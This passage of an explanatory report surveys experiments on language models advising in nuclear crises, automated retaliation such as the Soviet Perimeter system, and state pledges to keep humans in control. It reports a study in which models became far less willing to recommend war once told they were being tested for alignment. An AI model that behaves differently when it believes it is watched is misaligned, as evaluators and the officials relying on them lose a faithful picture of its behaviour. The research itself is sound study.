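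A model that was restrained in one area was not necessarily restrained in others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Nearly every answer from every model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

Limiting the models to a fixed list of answers probably made them look less cooperative than they were. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. In the escalation scenarios they chose it in only 12 of 64 answers, and most of the alternatives they proposed were close to options already on the list.

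### How much the question matters

The models' advice varied widely by country. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect sound advice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An earlier study by Jensen, which Elbaum and Panter describe, found that older models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That study covered force in general, so both results can be right, but together they are a reason not to assume that models always favour restraint for a particular country.

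Pressure had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Mentioning a tactical strike instead of a strategic one had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

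The language in which a model is run can change how often it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning without a launch, it still launched in 40 per cent of English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French. Five models launched in most runs regardless of language.

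Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs, which the prompt did not. But the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so an apparently neutral change in wording had about as large an effect as the change of language. The game was deliberately artificial, and Touchent presented it as a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

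*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a decision to start a war. In September, 20 recent models rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. They saw a low or high forecast for each of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7, so the models were mostly reluctant. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models.

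Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to fight. Civilian deaths became the most influential factor for 12 of them, mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. The added sentence also hints at the answer the tester wants, so the change need not involve deception. But a defence ministry that tells a system that it is being tested for alignment could approve one that is more willing to recommend war after the test.

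### From a game answer to real advice

These experiments are better evidence that language models can give unstable advice than that their advice would lead to more wars. Several models changed their answers when the wording, the country or the language changed, and sometimes when the same test was simply repeated. This inconsistency is a practical problem for any government that wants to rely on them.

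It is much less clear whether AI advice would make leaders more aggressive. The formula requires comparing *m*, the rate at which software would choose force, with *r*, the rate at which leaders would choose it in the same crises. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to their 151 scenarios, so nobody knows whether 8 or 23 per cent is high. Real states' record of not using nuclear weapons since 1945 is a poor baseline for a game, because human players also know that nobody will die. Lamparth's comparison with experts is the right kind, but it would need repeating with current models.

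The models also change faster than researchers can study them. The benchmark and Payne's games both used GPT-5.2. Chupilkin used GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may be steadier or more restrained, but the newer ones in Chupilkin's experiment were still sensitive to a single sentence. Armed forces may also keep using older versions after the public has switched to newer ones.

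A real AI adviser would have a different job from most of these models. Payne's models played national leaders with orders to win a contest, and the benchmark's models chose from a menu and could not ask questions. In a real government, an analyst would more likely ask a model to summarise intelligence or compare plans, then edit the answer and pass it up through several officials. This process could remove a wild recommendation, but it could also hide a subtler error, such as a missing option, because the cabinet would see only the finished brief.

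A more useful experiment would give the same crisis to several groups of experienced officials, some with AI advice and some without, and compare their decisions. Some of the advised groups could receive a warning and others a confident forecast of victory. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models working together, and for experts to answer their scenarios.

### Could AI challenge false assumptions?

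AI might prevent some wars by showing leaders that a plan is worse than it looks. Suppose Norland's plan to seize the pass has four stages, and a different general tells the cabinet that each has a 90 per cent chance of success. The ministers conclude that the whole plan is about 90 per cent likely to work. If the stages are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent needed to make an attack worthwhile. Any competent analyst could do this calculation, but software could do it for every plan, at any hour, without the career concerns that might influence an analyst.

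Erskine and Miller cite the philosopher Karina Vold, who argues that AI could help commanders to prioritise their options, picture a situation more clearly and make up for fatigue or strong emotion. Neil Renic, by contrast, argues that relying on such systems stops leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom they need. Both could be right about different uses, since ministers may think harder if they have to answer an AI's objections but stop thinking if they accept its conclusions.

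Payne's games give Vold's view some support, despite the many nuclear strikes in them. The models often identified dangers but responded to them poorly. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated dramatically on the same turn. Gemini raised the possibility that an opponent's empty threats might be cover for a real strike, but still predicted no strike. If these models had been advising people, their warnings would have reached someone who could take them more seriously.

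AI is not an independent check if it uses the same forecasts as everyone else. In Chupilkin's experiment, the chance of success usually influenced the models most. If Norland's generals exaggerate that chance, they may skew the AI's advice as well as the cabinet's judgment. Chupilkin also cites research showing that models adjust their answers to what the user believes, so a minister who asks how to win may never hear why Norland should not attack.

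Governments could reduce these problems with some of the testing methods that Jensen and colleagues recommend. Officials could ask the same question several times, reorder the options and report how often the answers differed. They could swap the countries' names to see whether the advice depended on who was asking. A separate team could also have a model make the best case against an attack, using intelligence that the planners had not selected.

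AI advice does not help leaders who are unwilling to listen. Before China intervened in Korea in 1950, its premier, Zhou Enlai, sent a warning through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, but officials in Washington decided that he was bluffing.

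## Automated retaliation and the credibility of threats

China meant its warning over Korea, but Washington did not believe it. Nuclear threats are often harder to believe, because carrying one out could destroy the country that made it. A government might try to overcome this doubt by letting a machine carry out the threat. That could prevent a war by deterring an attack, but it could also protect a state that has just started one.

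### Why giving up control can make a threat credible

In a hypothetical crisis, Norland and Sudland both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. Norland seizes a mountain pass and threatens to launch if Sudland counterattacks. The pass is worth 10 to each side, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. After a counterattack, Norland's president would have to choose between losing 10 and losing 1,000, and would surely give up the pass. Sudland's cabinet can predict this, so it ignores the threat.

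A nuclear threat can be hard to believe even when the threatened country cannot retaliate. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point to the norm against using nuclear weapons, which would make a launch politically damaging. Promises to protect allies raise similar doubts. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

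Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government threatens a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. He imagined two mountain climbers on one rope. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe it, since both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, both might fall by accident, and the second may give in. At the pass, even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war would give Sudland an average loss of 20, twice what it could gain by counterattacking.

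The game of chicken follows the same logic. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash.

Governments can give up some control over launching their weapons without automating the decision. They can put their forces on hair-trigger alert or let military commanders decide when to launch, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. But a person still has to order the launch and may refuse. A computer launches whenever the conditions set in its program are met, unless its designers have programmed it to take the consequences into account.

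### Deterring an attack or shielding one

An automated retaliation system can deter aggression or protect it, depending on what triggers the system. If Norland's system launches only after nuclear explosions on its own soil, it discourages a disarming strike and threatens nobody who leaves Norland alone. If it launches when Sudland tries to retake land that Norland has just occupied, it protects Norland's conquest. A government that expects this protection to work has more reason to start a war.

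Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build the defensive kind of automated retaliation system. They worry that hypersonic and stealthy missiles could destroy the country's command system before anyone ordered retaliation. Pakistan tried something like the offensive kind in 1999, though without automation. It sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation. India fought back and regained most of the ground.

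### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest real system was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes it partly from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped to build it. It worked in five steps:

1. A senior official switched it on during a crisis. Until then it lay semi-dormant.
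2. It monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the General Staff.
4. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. That person decided whether to launch. "Command missiles" would then fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving weapons.

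Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but not the launch. An officer who had lost contact with Moscow after nuclear explosions would have had little reason to doubt the attack, but could still have refused to kill millions of Americans. The United States built similar components, including command missiles and a worldwide sensor network. According to Thompson, fear of an accident kept it from combining them into a system for automatic retaliation.

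The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent because the system could not deter an enemy that didn't know about it. Specialists began writing about it in the early 1990s, but some people evidently still hadn't heard of it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* recounts that when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

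Even a secret system could have reassured Soviet leaders, because if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less need to launch on a doubtful warning of attack. Perimeter may therefore have made an accidental war less likely. But it is poor evidence that automation makes threats more believable, because Moscow hardly used it as a threat. Thompson said in 2009 that it was still in place, at a lower level of alert.

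### Experiments with the British public and Parliament

The evidence on credibility comes from experiments, because no state has used an automated launch system to coerce another. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran three experiments in Britain for *Delegating Destruction*. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is committed to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

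In one version, humans still decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI launches automatically if its warning systems detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
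|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing Putin's red line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first public sample, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents in the first survey that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that statement from the second survey because a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the fall in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

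The MPs' answers are more puzzling, because they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions but were less willing to defy the automated threat. They may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge. But a chance that is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent gives the same expected loss as a known chance of 40 per cent, so this explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself. Alternatively, MPs may have thought voters would more readily accept a decision to back down if they could point to an unprecedented machine, in which case automation would work partly by giving leaders an excuse.

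The MP result also rests on few people, since nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. Each MP read both versions, in random order, which makes small differences easier to detect but draws attention to the contrast. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research finding that this kind of design rarely distorts answers.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also compares both threats with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, the explicit threats provoked a backlash. People saw Russia as more dangerous, more of them wanted a significant rise in defence spending, and fewer supported nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly increase this backlash, perhaps because people were already alarmed. A state that already plans to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore provoke little extra backlash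 by automating it.

The public's fear of accidents might discourage a government from adopting an automated retaliation system. But it could also help that government frighten a rival, because the rival may also fear that the system will attack by accident.

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Both findings hold for the first public sample. In the second, only the effect on credibility was significant, and among MPs, only the effect on willingness to back down was significant.

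### Would a government really do it?

The surveys told respondents that the system was on, but a real government would have to prove it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell the rival in private. None of these would rule out a hidden override. Unlike a driver who sees the other car's steering wheel fly out of the window, Sudland could not tell whether Norland's president had kept control. The president would have good reason to keep it, so Sudland would still have to guess what a person would do.

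Norland could let Sudland's experts inspect the system, but the experts might learn how to disable it. In wargames that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a rival need not be certain the system is on to be deterred. The example of the pass seems to support this. If Sudland saw a one-in-twenty chance that the system was on and unstoppable, a counterattack would have an expected loss of 50, five times the value of the pass. But by the same arithmetic, ordinary nuclear threats should nearly always work too. In the first public sample, 56 per cent thought Russia would probably use nuclear weapons if NATO defied an explicit threat, yet 45 per cent supported defying it.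 Some may have thought that abandoning an ally would be worse, and others may not have reasoned in expected losses. In either case, a slightly higher risk might not change many people's minds.

A leader could also get much of the benefit without giving up control. Compared with the vague warning, the human-controlled nuclear threat moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and the automated threat moved them 0.56 points. The human-controlled threat therefore had about 70 per cent of the effect of the automated one.

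The experiments measured how the target of a threat would react, but not whether a leader would build an automated launch system. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. If so, Russia has less need for automated launch than a country with a small, exposed arsenal, even though Russia's Perimeter system is the closest precedent.

### False alarms and rival machines

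A machine that protects conquered territory has to react to much weaker evidence than Perimeter did. Perimeter needed signs of a nuclear explosion and the loss of contact with the leadership, while the system in the surveys needed only to detect a conventional missile launch or strike aircraft, both of which are common near a war.

Suppose Norland's sensors give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If an alarm alone triggers a launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear war during a 30-day crisis is about 3 per cent. The expected loss to Norland is 30, three times the value of the pass. If the system launches only when a communications link is also dead, and links fail by chance on one day in 100, the risk falls to about 0.03 per cent. The lower figure assumes that the two faults are unrelated, but an earthquake could disturb the seismic sensors and cut the cables at the same time.

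The people who supply a system's data can also bias it. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selective information that tended to confirm their fears. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

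In a game of chicken, a driver who gives up control wins only if the other driver can still swerve. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) calls the nuclear version an "algorithmic game of chicken". Suppose Norland's system will launch if Sudland counterattacks, and Sudland's will launch if Norland's troops are still in the pass at noon. If each government locked in its threat before learning of the other's, Sudland can no longer stop the war by choosing not to counterattack. Norland can still stop it by withdrawing before noon, but if the occupation itself also triggers Sudland's system, nobody can stop the war.

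Two systems that respond only to nuclear explosions on their own country's territory are safer, because neither is triggered as long as nobody attacks. But a mistaken launch by one would trigger the other. If each had a 3 per cent chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 6 per cent. Conventional systems can also trigger each other, but a nuclear exchange could kill millions before anyone stopped it.

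### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the American group last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements:

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | A human will always be "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
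| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons will continue at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| France | Humans will control all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (a joint commitment with the United States and Britain) |
| China | Humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (a joint statement with the United States) |
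| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the country's top leaders |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | It supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. Russia made its statement in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

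The American and French wording is the broadest, because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision. A pledge that covers only the decision would let AI assess an attack and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. It might also permit a revived Perimeter, since an officer made the final choice in that system. Russia's promise of oversight by its top leaders is harder to reconcile with Perimeter, because the system transferred authority when those leaders seemed to be dead. But Russia could argue that its leaders had exercised oversight when they switched the system on.

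Outsiders cannot verify these promises, because inspectors would struggle to establish whether launch software waits for a person. Governments therefore face almost the same problem whether they want to prove that they have kept humans in control or that they have removed them. Inspectors could check a physical safeguard, such as a launch circuit that two people must close by hand, more easily than software, but they could not rule out a second, hidden circuit.

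The Arms Control Association finds that human control in nuclear operations has no agreed definition and that the major nuclear powers are holding no active talks on enforcing it. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

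Countries without nuclear weapons have little leverage over how nuclear-armed states control theirs. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, at a conference that all nine of those states had boycotted, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

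New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February, and the NPT conference ended without agreement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that states might find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. The MPs' answers give that idea some support, because if automation adds so little to an explicit threat, a state would lose little by renouncing it.
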